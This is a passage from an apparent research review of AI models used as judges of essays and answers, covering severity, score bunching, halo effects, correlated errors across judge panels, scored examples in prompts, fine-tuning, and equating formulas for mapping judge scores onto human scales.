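The Portuguese human scores came from websites that correct practice essays. Each essay has one set of scores, with no information about who gave them or how well two such raters would agree. If those scores contain a lot of random error, even an excellent judge would correlate poorly with them. On the ASAP essays, the best judge on each set correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the other trained rater reached 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best judge did better than the second rater. So the correlations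 of 0.47 to 0.56 on the Portuguese essays understate how well these models can rank writing.

The 219-point range is more reliable because it is the difference between two judges' averages on identical essays, so the human score cancels out. The weak human reference does make it uncertain how severe any one judge is compared with a well-trained rater.

#### Severity and the choice of judge

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the ranking of judges by QWK. The audit estimated each judge's offset on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was 0.029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107. This is a null result, but the test couldn't have detected an effect smaller than about 0.11. Sunkavalli had also predicted that model updates would shift severity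 without changing agreement, but agreement usually changed too.

### Scores that bunch in the middle

An average offset can hide larger errors at the two ends of the scale. In the audit's Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. This looks like the narrow judge's error combined with severity.

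Part of the pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. An essay with a very high human score is probably good, but it is also more likely than most to have received a generous score by luck. A judge that doesn't share the lucky error will score it lower. The reverse happens at the bottom of the scale. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes a judge's scores look bunched toward the middle whenever someone sorts essays by error-prone scores and then compares the judge with those scores.

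Sunkavalli avoided the problem with the ASAP essays by sorting them by the first rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with the second rater's, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. All 11 judges still bunched their scores on two of the four essay sets. A third set showed no bunching, and on the fourth, which contained long stories, the typical judge spread its scores too widely. The bunching is real, but it depends on the task, and the Portuguese figures overstate it.

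Where scores bunch together, this helps weak writers and hurts strong ones. Adding a fixed number of points to every score can't fix it, because the correction that suits an average essay is too large for a weak one and too small for a strong one.

### Why repeating the scoring doesn't help much

An AI judge may give the same essay a different score each time, so averaging several attempts seems a natural remedy. The audit shows how much there is to gain. Because all 12 judges scored each of the 977 Portuguese essays three times, Sunkavalli could divide the variation in the scores by source:

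| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| A judge's particular view of an essay | 14.3% |
| A judge's particular view of a topic | 1.0% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the random variation between those scores. It does not change the judge's severity or its tendency to overrate some essays and underrate others.

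The judges easily passed the preregistered test of consistency. Nine reached the target reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, one judge gave identical scores every time.

To measure accuracy on the ASAP essays, the audit compared each judge's typical error with the typical gap between the two trained raters. Even after averaging three scorings, the best judge's error was smaller than the raters' gap on only one of four sets, at 2.63 points against 2.74. On another set, its error was 3.54 points against a gap of 1.88. Sunkavalli concluded that the results did not support the prediction that repeated scoring would make judges as accurate as humans.

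A rough calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that scoring each essay more times would barely reduce its error. Its typical error on the Portuguese essays was 243 points, so its average squared error was about 59,000. If its scores varied between attempts as much as the average judge's, the variation left after three scorings would account for only about 630 of that. Unlimited further scorings would then reduce the typical error to about 242 points.

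### A halo result that reversed

The audit's preregistered halo test seemed to show that AI judges were worse than people. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model to separate halo from real links between qualities. It predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The differences between the actual and predicted scores should be unrelated across competencies. If they rise and fall together, an overall impression may be influencing the separate scores.

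The average correlation among these unexplained parts was 0.264 for the AI judges and 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.10 by only 0.016. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays scored on five competencies, and the human figure came from English essays with different scoring categories, so the essays and categories might explain the whole difference.

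Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays, on the same qualities, as the human raters, and the result turned around:

| | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no AI judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The second comparison is better matched, but it isn't decisive, because Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the first result and might not have done so if that result had gone the other way. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. It is still unclear whether AI judges show more halo than trained raters.

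### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

The audit's human comparisons use two raters per essay, and many other studies average several raters' scores to get a better reference. Averaging can mislead researchers when they then test whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, examined this problem using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had independently rated each of 1,182 answers on three rubrics. Task quality covers whether the answer does what the question requires, which raters can check. Linguistic acceptability covers whether it sounds natural to a native speaker, and hallucination covers whether it contains unsupported content. The study treats the last two rubrics as subjective.

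On task quality, two people's scores correlated at 0.474 on average. The AI judges' scores correlated at 0.519 with the average of all three people. The judges had an easier target, because averaging cancels some of the human error, so their higher correlation doesn't show that they outperform a human rater.

If the raters have the same spread and agree equally well with each other, the size of the advantage follows from the usual formula for the variance of an average. Write $r_{JH}$ for the judge's correlation with one person, $r_{HH}$ for the correlation between two people, and $m$ for the number of people in the average. The judge's correlation with the average is then

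$$r_{J\bar{H}} = r_{JH}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

The judges' average correlation with a single person was 0.418. With three raters and $r_{HH}=0.474$, the square root is about 1.24, so averaging the raters' scores raises the correlation to 0.418 × 1.24 = 0.519, and the judges' apparent advantage over the human raters came entirely from this averaging.

The study's matched comparison removes it. The researchers set one rater aside and averaged the other two. They compared both the AI judge and the rater they had set aside with that average, and repeated the process so that each person took a turn. Judge and human then face the same target with the same amount of noise. On task quality, the person came out at a correlation of about 0.55 and the judges at about 0.49. (The study reports these results as angles, whose cosines are the correlations.)

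Comparing pairs of individual raters also keeps the targets equal, and it allows a three-way comparison:

| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Most of this gap disappeared on the checkable rubric.

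These correlations don't count errors in level or spread. The judges' scores had 69% to 78% of the spread of a human rater's, and the spread was narrowest on task quality, where their ranking was best. Measured by QWK, which does count these errors, the judges' agreement with people falls to 73% of the human figure on task quality and to 52% and 56% on the other two rubrics.

The study covers 42 judges, but the figures in the table come from only GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 27 are modified versions of three models, which the researchers used to test repairs. The repairs were more successful at widening the spread of scores than at improving their order. The modified versions scored a separate set of health answers. On those answers, the unmodified judges' average correlation with people was 0.093, compared with 0.180 between judges. But that dataset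 merges 15 annotators into one set of scores without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other. The low correlation with people could mean that the judges' scores didn't reflect what people cared about, that the human scores were very noisy, or both.

The comparison between checkable and subjective rubrics also includes only one checkable rubric. The gap varied greatly by language. The judges' agreement with each other exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

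### "The judges agree, so they are right"

Developers often use several AI judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the score is correct, assuming that separate judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent and the judges share the human standard rather than some other preference.

#### Shared mistakes

If two judges' mistakes are correlated, the second opinion adds less than it appears to. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, a standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

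$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The same measure gave 5.79 independent judges for human annotators.

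When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Panel members would tend to make mistakes on the same items just because some items are harder than others. Kohli accounted for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed on them. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups.

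Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The three models averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 66% for five small open models given the same prompt. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models came from three different companies. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

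A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. Adding the five small models to six stronger ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three strong models. The formula measures how much extra evidence the judges' agreement provides, and a panel of excellent judges may be accurate without much of it.

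A judge's mistakes matter most when the model it grades makes them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. Some judges overstated accuracy even more for models from their own provider.

#### A shared standard that differs from the human one

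AI judges can also agree with each other because they share priorities that people may not. In the Mukherjee study's health data, a parent asked which hospital department should stitch a child's cut forehead to avoid a large scar. The models favored a plastic surgeon. The human view took cost and access into account, since emergency doctors handle many such cuts well. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

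If the judges had no errors in common, averaging enough of them would cancel the errors out. Mukherjee and colleagues tried averaging their five judges, using the matched comparison. On task quality, the average of two judges already did better than a single person. On linguistic acceptability, going from one judge to five raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.38, and they project about 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges, compared with 0.43 for a single person. For hallucinations, they project about 0.43, compared with 0.44 for a single person.

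Averaging clearly helps, and the remaining gaps are small. But even an unlimited panel of AI judges falls short of a single human rater on both subjective rubrics, because the judges share a preference that adding more judges of the same kind can't average out.

#### Noise in the human scores

AI judges may agree with each other more than with people simply because the human scores are noisy. Random error in the human scores lowers every judge's agreement with them but doesn't affect the judges' agreement with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed more with each other than with people on all seven of their response sets with ordered scales, and they name noisy human scores and an offset shared by the judges as possible causes.

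Comparing the judges with individual human raters helps show whether noise in the labels explains the judges' low agreement with them. On essays by English learners, the judges had an average QWK of 0.38 with each other and only 0.18 with the human labels, while individual raters reached 0.50 with their colleagues. The raters faced similar noise and did much better, so noise can't be the main explanation for the judges' low agreement on these essays. On answers to questions from an online forum, the judges had 0.70 with each other and 0.46 with the labels, but individual raters reached only 0.39 with their colleagues. In this case, the judges' close agreement with each other isn't evidence that they were worse than a person. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because the labels average one more rating than the target used for each rater.

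When AI judges agree with each other more than with humans, that alone doesn't show that the judges share a mistake. Finding out requires several independent human ratings of the same responses, and a person measured against the same reference as the judge.

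## Scored examples in the judge's prompt

An AI judge that has only a rubric can score far from the human scale. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 use a rubric to score 1,783 school essays from 1 to 6. The two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27, while ChatGPT averaged 1.90. Its prompt described each level but included no essay that had earned a 4, so it didn't show how good such an essay usually is.

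The closest equivalent to showing a new human rater exemplars is to put scored responses in the AI judge's prompt alongside the one to be scored. Machine-learning researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples zero-shot. The examples don't change the model, so the judge has to process them again with every response, whereas a NAEP rater studies the anchor papers during training and then scores thousands of answers.

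### Ways of presenting an anchor set

An AI judge that grades essays from 1 to 5 might have a hundred human-graded essays available as examples. They won't all fit comfortably in its prompt, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

A fixed set has one or two scored essays per grade, and the judge sees the same set with every new essay. This is closest to human practice, because every essay is judged by the same standard. A shorter version contains only the best and worst essays, sometimes with an average one. It shows the judge both ends of the scale, but the judge has to rely on the rubric for the boundaries between the middle grades.

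With retrieval, a program chooses different examples for each new essay. It converts every text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, and picks the scored essays closest to the new one. These examples are more likely to take the same approach or contain the same mistakes as the new essay. But two equally good essays may be judged against different examples, and if all the retrieved essays have a grade of 3, the judge sees no examples from the ends of the scale. The program can cover the whole scale by retrieving the most similar essay at each grade.

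The prompt can also present the examples as a conversation in which the judge grades each example and then receives the human grade, before grading the new essay. This resembles a practice round, but the judge retains nothing for the next essay unless the prompt repeats the whole exchange.

### Human scores and the judge's own scores

A scored example helps anchor a judge to the human scale only if its score reflects that scale. The strict judge from earlier, for instance, scores everything one point too low. If its prompt includes an essay that experts gave a 4, the judge has evidence that its own score of 3 would be too severe. If the judge scored the example itself, the same essay appears in the prompt with a 3, which reinforces the error.

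An example the judge scored itself might still help by giving it the same point of comparison each time, which could make its scores more consistent. It might also lead the judge to use more of the scale. But the example doesn't show what score people would give the essay, so the judge's scores could become more consistent and still be too low.

Research papers use words like "calibration" and "anchoring" both for examples scored by humans and for examples scored by the judge itself. The essay-scoring experiments below used human scores, while a well-controlled experiment on chatbot answers used the judge's own scores.

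### Twelve essays and a large gain

The clearest recent gain comes from *Specialists or Generalists?*, in which Idowu and Almasoud (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to score 450 essays by American students. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection than the ASAP essays in Sunkavalli's audit, and had human scores from 1 to 6. The judge received the full official rubric in one condition, and in the other it also received 12 human-scored essays from outside the test set, two for each score level.

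The examples raised QWK from 0.57 to 0.72, which takes the judge past the common acceptance threshold of 0.70. Exact agreement rose much less, from 49.1% to 54.0%, or 22 more essays out of 450. The results at each level show where those essays were:

| Human score | Number of essays | Exact agreement, rubric only | Exact agreement, with 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 120 | 55.8% | 55.0% |
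| 3 | 168 | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 103 | 42.7% | 61.2% |
| 5 | 26 | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 0% | 33.3% |

Almost all the improvement was among the better essays. With examples, the judge matched the human score on 19 more essays at level 4 and six more at level 5, but on six fewer at level 3. Without examples, it often gave a 3 or 4 to an essay that people had given a 5 or 6. The examples reduced this error, but the judge still missed 18 of the 26 essays at level 5.

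QWK probably rose more than exact agreement because some of the remaining misses became smaller. Idowu and Almasoud don't report the average or spread of the judge's scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge scoring less severely and how much from better ranking.

They also tested a judge that used three prompts to assess content, structure and language, and a fourth to combine the results. With only the rubric, its QWK was 0.59, barely better than the single prompt's. Adding the same 12 examples raised it to 0.75. With this judge, the examples also helped with weak essays, raising exact agreement at level 1 from 57% to 73%. Under a rule in the fourth prompt, a score of 1 from any of the other three made the final score 1, so an example that helped just one of them identify a very weak essay could change the final score.

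The study used only one set of examples and reports no confidence intervals. The 450 essays came from seven writing tasks, and 12 examples can't show every level of every task. A separate anchor set for each task, as NAEP uses, might have worked better, but the study didn't test this.

### Comparing sets of examples on Austrian exams

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) compared several ways of choosing examples. It used 101 final-year school exams in German, each containing two texts. One human grader had marked each exam for content, structure, language and style. Austrian grades run from 1, the best, to 5, a fail.

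The researchers started with four open models, but only Llama 3.3 70B gave varied grades and reliably produced usable output. Mixtral gave nearly every text a 3, even with examples of the best, average and worst work in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1 never gave a grade better than 3. Examples evidently don't help a judge that can't make use of them, so the full comparison used only Llama:

| Examples in the prompt | QWK for the final grade |
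|---|---|
| None, rubric only | 0.29 |
| Fixed set: best, average and worst | 0.46 |
| Most similar text | 0.48 |
| Four most similar texts | 0.47 |
| Seven most similar texts | 0.38 |
| Similar texts, one at each grade | 0.46 |
| Similar texts, two at each grade | 0.34 |
| Conversation: best, average and worst | 0.40 |
| Conversation: one text at each grade | 0.25 |

All but one of these sets beat the rubric alone. The exception was the conversation that covered every grade, which a testing organization would probably consider the most complete. Adding more examples also reduced agreement, both for similar texts and for sets that covered every grade. Kubesch and colleagues suspect that long prompts overloaded the model. Long prompts also raised the time for one exam from about four minutes to as much as twelve and a half.

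The small differences in the table mean little. A correlation of about 0.45 from 100 exams has a standard error of roughly 0.08, and QWK is about as uncertain. Most of the methods also had only one run. The reported accuracy percentages suggest that the methods didn't all grade the same exams, because the percentages are consistent with 101 exams for the rubric alone but only 78 for the single most similar text and 80 for the all-grades conversation.

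The best method also depends on which scores are compared. For structure in the first text, the rubric alone gave a QWK of 0.09, the single most similar text as an example gave 0.22, and a mixed conversation with three examples for the first text and five for the second gave 0.55. On the final grade, the single example did slightly better than the mixed conversation, at 0.48 against 0.43. The final grade averages and rounds the separate marks, so errors in them can cancel out, and Kubesch and colleagues doubt that the single example's high result reflects real grading ability.

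The conversations corrected the narrow judge's error. With only the rubric or retrieved texts, Llama kept its grades in the middle of the scale and never gave a 1, but with a conversation it used all five grades. A wider range of grades doesn't necessarily mean that each exam gets the right one. A judge that uses the extremes can also make larger mistakes than one that always stays near 3, which may be why the conversations improved some of the separate marks but not the final grade.

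### Order, balance and the judge's starting point

Examples can also raise or lower a judge's scores for reasons unrelated to the new response. In the Austrian team's early trials, conversations that ran from the best text to the worst made the judge too harsh, and the reverse order made it too generous. The last examples seemed to have the most influence. Mixed orders led to worse grading of the strongest and weakest texts, so they didn't solve the problem.

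Researchers have measured recency bias in AI judges, where a weak final anchor paper leads the judge to mark the next essay down. A human trainer would rarely need to worry about this with raters. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 72 essays by English learners. Experts had rated a third of the essays high, a third medium and a third low.

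Yoshida wrote one prompt without examples and 117 with one to three examples. The 117 prompts covered every possible sequence of low, medium and high ratings, including repeats such as high, high, low, with three different sets of essays for each sequence. The six models produced 50,976 scores in all. A regression then separated the effect of the last example's rating from that of how many examples had each rating.

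Ending the list of examples with a high-rated one instead of a low-rated one raised the scores given by the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 by roughly 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with the number of examples at each rating held constant. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the estimated difference was less than 0.1. The balance of ratings among the examples mattered less, and its effect wasn't always in the expected direction. Including more low-rated examples slightly raised the scores from the same version of GPT-3.5.

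Recency bias can help or hurt, depending on whether the judge already scores too high or too low. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to score too high and the November 2023 version too low. By the same kind of estimate, ending with a low-rated example instead of a high-rated one raised the June version's QWK by about 0.09 and lowered the November version's by about 0.10. The low-rated example seems to have lowered the scores both versions gave, which reduced the June version's error and increased the November version's. Yoshida warns that this explanation doesn't fit all the results.

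An improvement from adding examples doesn't prove that the judge has learned the human standard. An unrelated bias may happen to offset the judge's severity, and changing the model can then undo the benefit. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had its highest average agreement with no examples.

The effect of examples varies by task, even with the same model. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, tested GPT-4 on the eight essay sets in the original ASAP collection. Adding examples to a prompt that already included the rubric raised the average QWK from 0.34 to 0.47. Agreement more than doubled on set 6, from 0.34 to 0.73, but fell slightly on set 3, from 0.37 to 0.33. Both sets asked students to write about a passage they had read, and their scales differed by only one point, so neither the type of task nor the length of the scale obviously explains the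 difference.

On Set 2, GPT-4 reached 0.40 with neither a rubric nor examples. Adding the rubric reduced this to 0.30, and adding examples raised it only to 0.34. A study with a rubric-only baseline would therefore show a gain from examples, even though GPT-4 did better with neither.

Idowu and Almasoud's examples considerably improved GPT-5.1's agreement, although the much earlier January 2024 version of GPT-4 seemed not to need examples. The two studies used different essays and scales, so they don't show how the need for examples changes as models improve, but they do show that a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

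### A reference answer that the model scored itself

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a different kind of reference example on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each question has four answers, one of which is known to be the best. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and it got a question right only if it scored the best answer higher than each of the other three.

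The test covered 1,753 questions in five categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For each question, the researchers randomly picked a second question, usually from the same category, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score one answer to it once. They put the second question, its answer and the score in the prompt as a reference for scoring all four answers to the first question. No person had scored the reference answer.

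Lail and Markham compared this with two other techniques. One was averaging eight scores for each answer instead of using a single score. The other was adding one sentence about what to look for, which they wrote for each category before collecting any data. For mathematics, the sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 as the judge:

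| Prompt | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a good reference answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| With a bad reference answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With one good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| With an answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With one score per answer, a reference added about one to two points. The margin of error for the standard prompt was 2.1 points either way, so this gain is uncertain. After averaging, the references made essentially no difference. The one-sentence criterion added 3.0 points with one score per answer and 2.1 points after averaging.

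The category of the reference answer hardly mattered, since good answers from the same category and from a different one both gave 72.4%. An answer from a different category should have helped less if the references had taught the judge what a good mathematical solution looks like. Lail and Markham suggest that a reference helps the judge use the scale more consistently, and that averaging already removes most of the same noise.

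Ties may also be part of the explanation. Single scores produced ties on 20.4% of questions, and averaging cut this to 4.5%. Since ties counted as mistakes, anything that made the judge spread out its scores could raise accuracy without improving its judgment. A reference answer might do this for single scores but add little once averaging has broken most of the ties. The study doesn't report how often ties occurred with reference answers, so this is a guess.

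The criterion corrected a more specific problem with the standard prompt, which told the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and detail. These are poor guides to whether a mathematical proof works. Adding the criterion raised accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2%, by far the largest gain in any category. Adding a bad reference answer as well didn't improve accuracy further. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with eight scores per answer, it reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%, the same as with the standard prompt.

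These results provide little evidence about whether human-scored exemplars can anchor a judge. The references contained no human scores, and the benchmark measured whether the judge picked the best of four answers. If a reference made the judge score all four answers two points lower, the winner would normally stay the same, so the judge's scores could move much closer to the human scale, or much further from it, without changing its accuracy. The experiment also covered only short questions and answers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off.

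### Examples, fine-tuning and rescaling

Fine-tuning trains the model further on human-scored responses instead of putting them in the prompt. With enough data, it can work much better than examples. In Xiao's experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached an average QWK of 0.74, while the stronger GPT-4 reached 0.47 with examples. But the fine-tuned model had trained on 80% of the essays in each set, which for most sets meant more than a thousand human scores.

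Mukherjee and colleagues compared several repairs on their Indian health answers, where unmodified judges had agreed with people very poorly. They used three open models: Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, Google's Gemma 3 and Cohere's Aya Expanse. Each judge rated 405 answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the correlation with the human ratings across all four qualities:

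| Repair | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuning, then training on human preferences | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Trained judge with three human-rated examples | 0.184 | not tested | not tested |

The study's headline comparison is between Sarvam-M's correlation of 0.184 with scored examples and 0.081, the average for the three unmodified models. Sarvam-M started at 0.106, so the examples raised its correlation by about 0.08, not 0.10. For Gemma 3, examples and fine-tuning gave nearly equal results. For Aya Expanse, fine-tuning helped, but examples had almost no effect.

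Prompting with examples still used far fewer human ratings than fine-tuning. The prompts included at most three examples for each combination of language and quality, or no more than 36 ratings in total, while the fine-tuning data contained 5,683. The comparison also slightly favors fine-tuning because the researchers trained several versions and the table shows the best one for each model.

The combination of training and examples, which the study calls demonstration-anchored calibration, didn't beat the simple prompt overall. But it improved Sarvam-M's correlation on all four separate qualities, while examples alone left completeness unchanged. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Sarvam-M with one example in every training prompt. This version reached only 0.106, but it reached 0.177 when the scoring prompt included three examples. The benefit seems to have come mainly from the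 examples present during scoring.

Fine-tuning mainly widened the spread of the judges' scores, on average from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it. The average correlation rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. On accuracy, the fine-tuned judges' scores were more than twice as spread out as people's.

The researchers also tried a score mapping that stretches and shifts a judge's scores to fit a set of human ratings. This can't improve the correlation for a single quality, but it can make some difference when the correlation combines four qualities, because it can correct a judge that is severe on one and lenient on another. With too few ratings, the mapping can also fit random noise.

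The results showed both effects. The trained Sarvam-M judge had a correlation of 0.136 before adjustment. Adjusting its scores using five human-rated answers lowered the correlation on the remaining answers to 0.044. The correlation was 0.112 with 40 answers and 0.144 with 160, still well below the 0.184 with examples in the prompt. Gemma 3 never improved on its original 0.154. Correlation is a poor test of rescaling, though, because rescaling is mainly meant to correct severity and spread.

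Even the best of these judges agreed very little with people. Its correlation of 0.184 means that a straight-line prediction from its scores explains only about 3% of the variation in the human ratings. Some of the remaining variation must be human error, but we can't tell how much from the health data. Examples made a poor judge somewhat better, but there is no evidence here that it became good enough to replace a human rater.

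### Why the results differ

The large gain with GPT-5.1 is consistent with the lack of a gain on RewardBench 2. The first experiment gave the judge human scores and measured QWK, while the second gave it its own scores and measured whether it ranked the best answer first. Correcting the judge's severity would clearly raise QWK but would hardly change which answer it ranked first.

How much scored examples help also depends on the judge's existing faults. Seeing what people accept as a 5 helps a judge that is too severe more than a judge that is already at the right level. If the judge's main fault is putting responses in the wrong order, the examples have to show which qualities people value, and a handful of scores may not be enough. A bare rating of 1 doesn't show that a health answer lost a point for recommending an expensive specialist. Explanatory notes like those on NAEP's anchor papers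 would at least give the reason.

The studies also differ in how closely the examples resemble the new responses, how long the texts are and how well each model handles a long prompt. Twelve essays helped GPT-5.1, but ten Austrian exam texts helped Llama less than five did. It is unclear from these two results whether the model, the length of the texts or the examples themselves limit how many examples help.

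### What a fair test would hold constant

The most informative experiment would keep the example texts the same and change only the scores attached to them. Each version of the prompt would then isolate a different benefit:

| Examples in the prompt | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|
| None, rubric only | Starting point |
| Twelve responses without scores | Familiarity with typical responses |
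| The same responses with the judge's own scores | A consistent point of comparison |
| The same responses with human scores | Information about the human scale |

If the third version did as well as the fourth, the human scores would not be the reason for the improvement. Idowu and Almasoud tested only the first and last versions, and Lail and Markham tested the first and a single-example form of the third. Another version could attach the human scores to the wrong responses. If that also improved agreement, the judge would be learning the general distribution of scores but not what earns them.

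Everything else would have to stay fixed, including the model version, the rubric, the new responses and the number of times the judge scores each response. The number of scores matters because averaging eight of them removed the benefit of a reference answer on RewardBench 2. Comparing one score without examples to an average of eight with them would make a gain from averaging look like a gain from the examples.

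The experiment should repeat each version with several sets of examples in several orders and report how much the results vary, because one set in one order could do unusually well by chance. Yoshida's design did this for ratings and order, but with only 72 essays to score. Each set should cover the same points on the scale, and the examples should come from the same task as the new responses unless the aim is to test whether they work across tasks.

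The results should show severity, spread and ranking separately, and compare the judge with a second trained person who scored the same responses. They should also include a judge that sees no examples but whose scores are adjusted with a formula fitted to the same twelve human-scored responses. If that judge agreed with people just as well, the examples would have achieved no more than a simple correction, while making the prompt longer for every response.

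## Mapping a judge's scores onto the human scale

Score mapping adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge or its prompt. The judge first scores an anchor set, and a researcher fits a formula that converts those scores to the human ones. The researcher then applies the formula to every new score the judge gives.

Two versions of a test are rarely equally difficult, so testing organizations have long used similar formulas to adjust the scores, a process called equating. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to collect the data. In the simplest one for comparing two versions, a single group of people takes both. An anchor set for an AI judge has the same design, with responses in place of the people and two scorers in place of the two versions.

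The comparison is imperfect because test developers write both versions of a test to measure the same thing, while a judge and a human rater may reward different qualities. If they do, a formula can convert the judge's scores to the human scale, but the converted scores won't mean the same thing as human scores.

### The main formulas

The *equate Package Vignette*, the documentation for an equating program, lists mean, linear and equipercentile equating as the traditional methods. In the formulas below, $x$ is the judge's score for a new response. As before, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores ($h$) and the AI judge's scores ($a$), calculated here on the anchor set.

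Mean equating, or a mean offset, adds the same number of points to every score:

$$g(x) = x + (\mu_h - \mu_a)$$

Shifting every judge score by the difference between the average human and judge scores assumes that the judge is equally severe along the whole scale. Because this method needs only that one difference, a small anchor set can be enough.

Linear equating corrects the spread as well:

$$g(x) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_a}(x - \mu_a)$$

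A response one standard deviation above the judge's mean receives a score one standard deviation above the human mean. This assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape once their means and spreads match. The formula doesn't use information about which human score belongs to which response, so shuffling the human scores within the anchor set wouldn't change it.

Regression does use the pairs. It predicts the human score from the judge's score, using their correlation $r$:

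$$g(x) = \mu_h + r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_a}(x - \mu_a)$$

Linear regression assumes that the average human score rises in a straight line with the judge's score. The weaker the correlation, the closer every prediction is to the human mean. *Equating Test Scores (Without IRT)* (Livingston, 2004), a booklet for new statistical staff at ETS, distinguishes equating from this kind of statistical prediction.

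Equipercentile mapping matches ranks:

$$g(x) = F_h^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big)$$

Here $F_a(x)$ is the share of anchor responses that the judge scored at or below $x$, and $F_h^{-1}$ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. A score at the judge's 70th percentile becomes the score at the human 70th percentile. The method assumes that equal ranks should get equal scores, and it can fit a curved relationship between the two sets of scores, which a straight line cannot. But it requires estimating two whole distributions, and their ends depend on very few responses.

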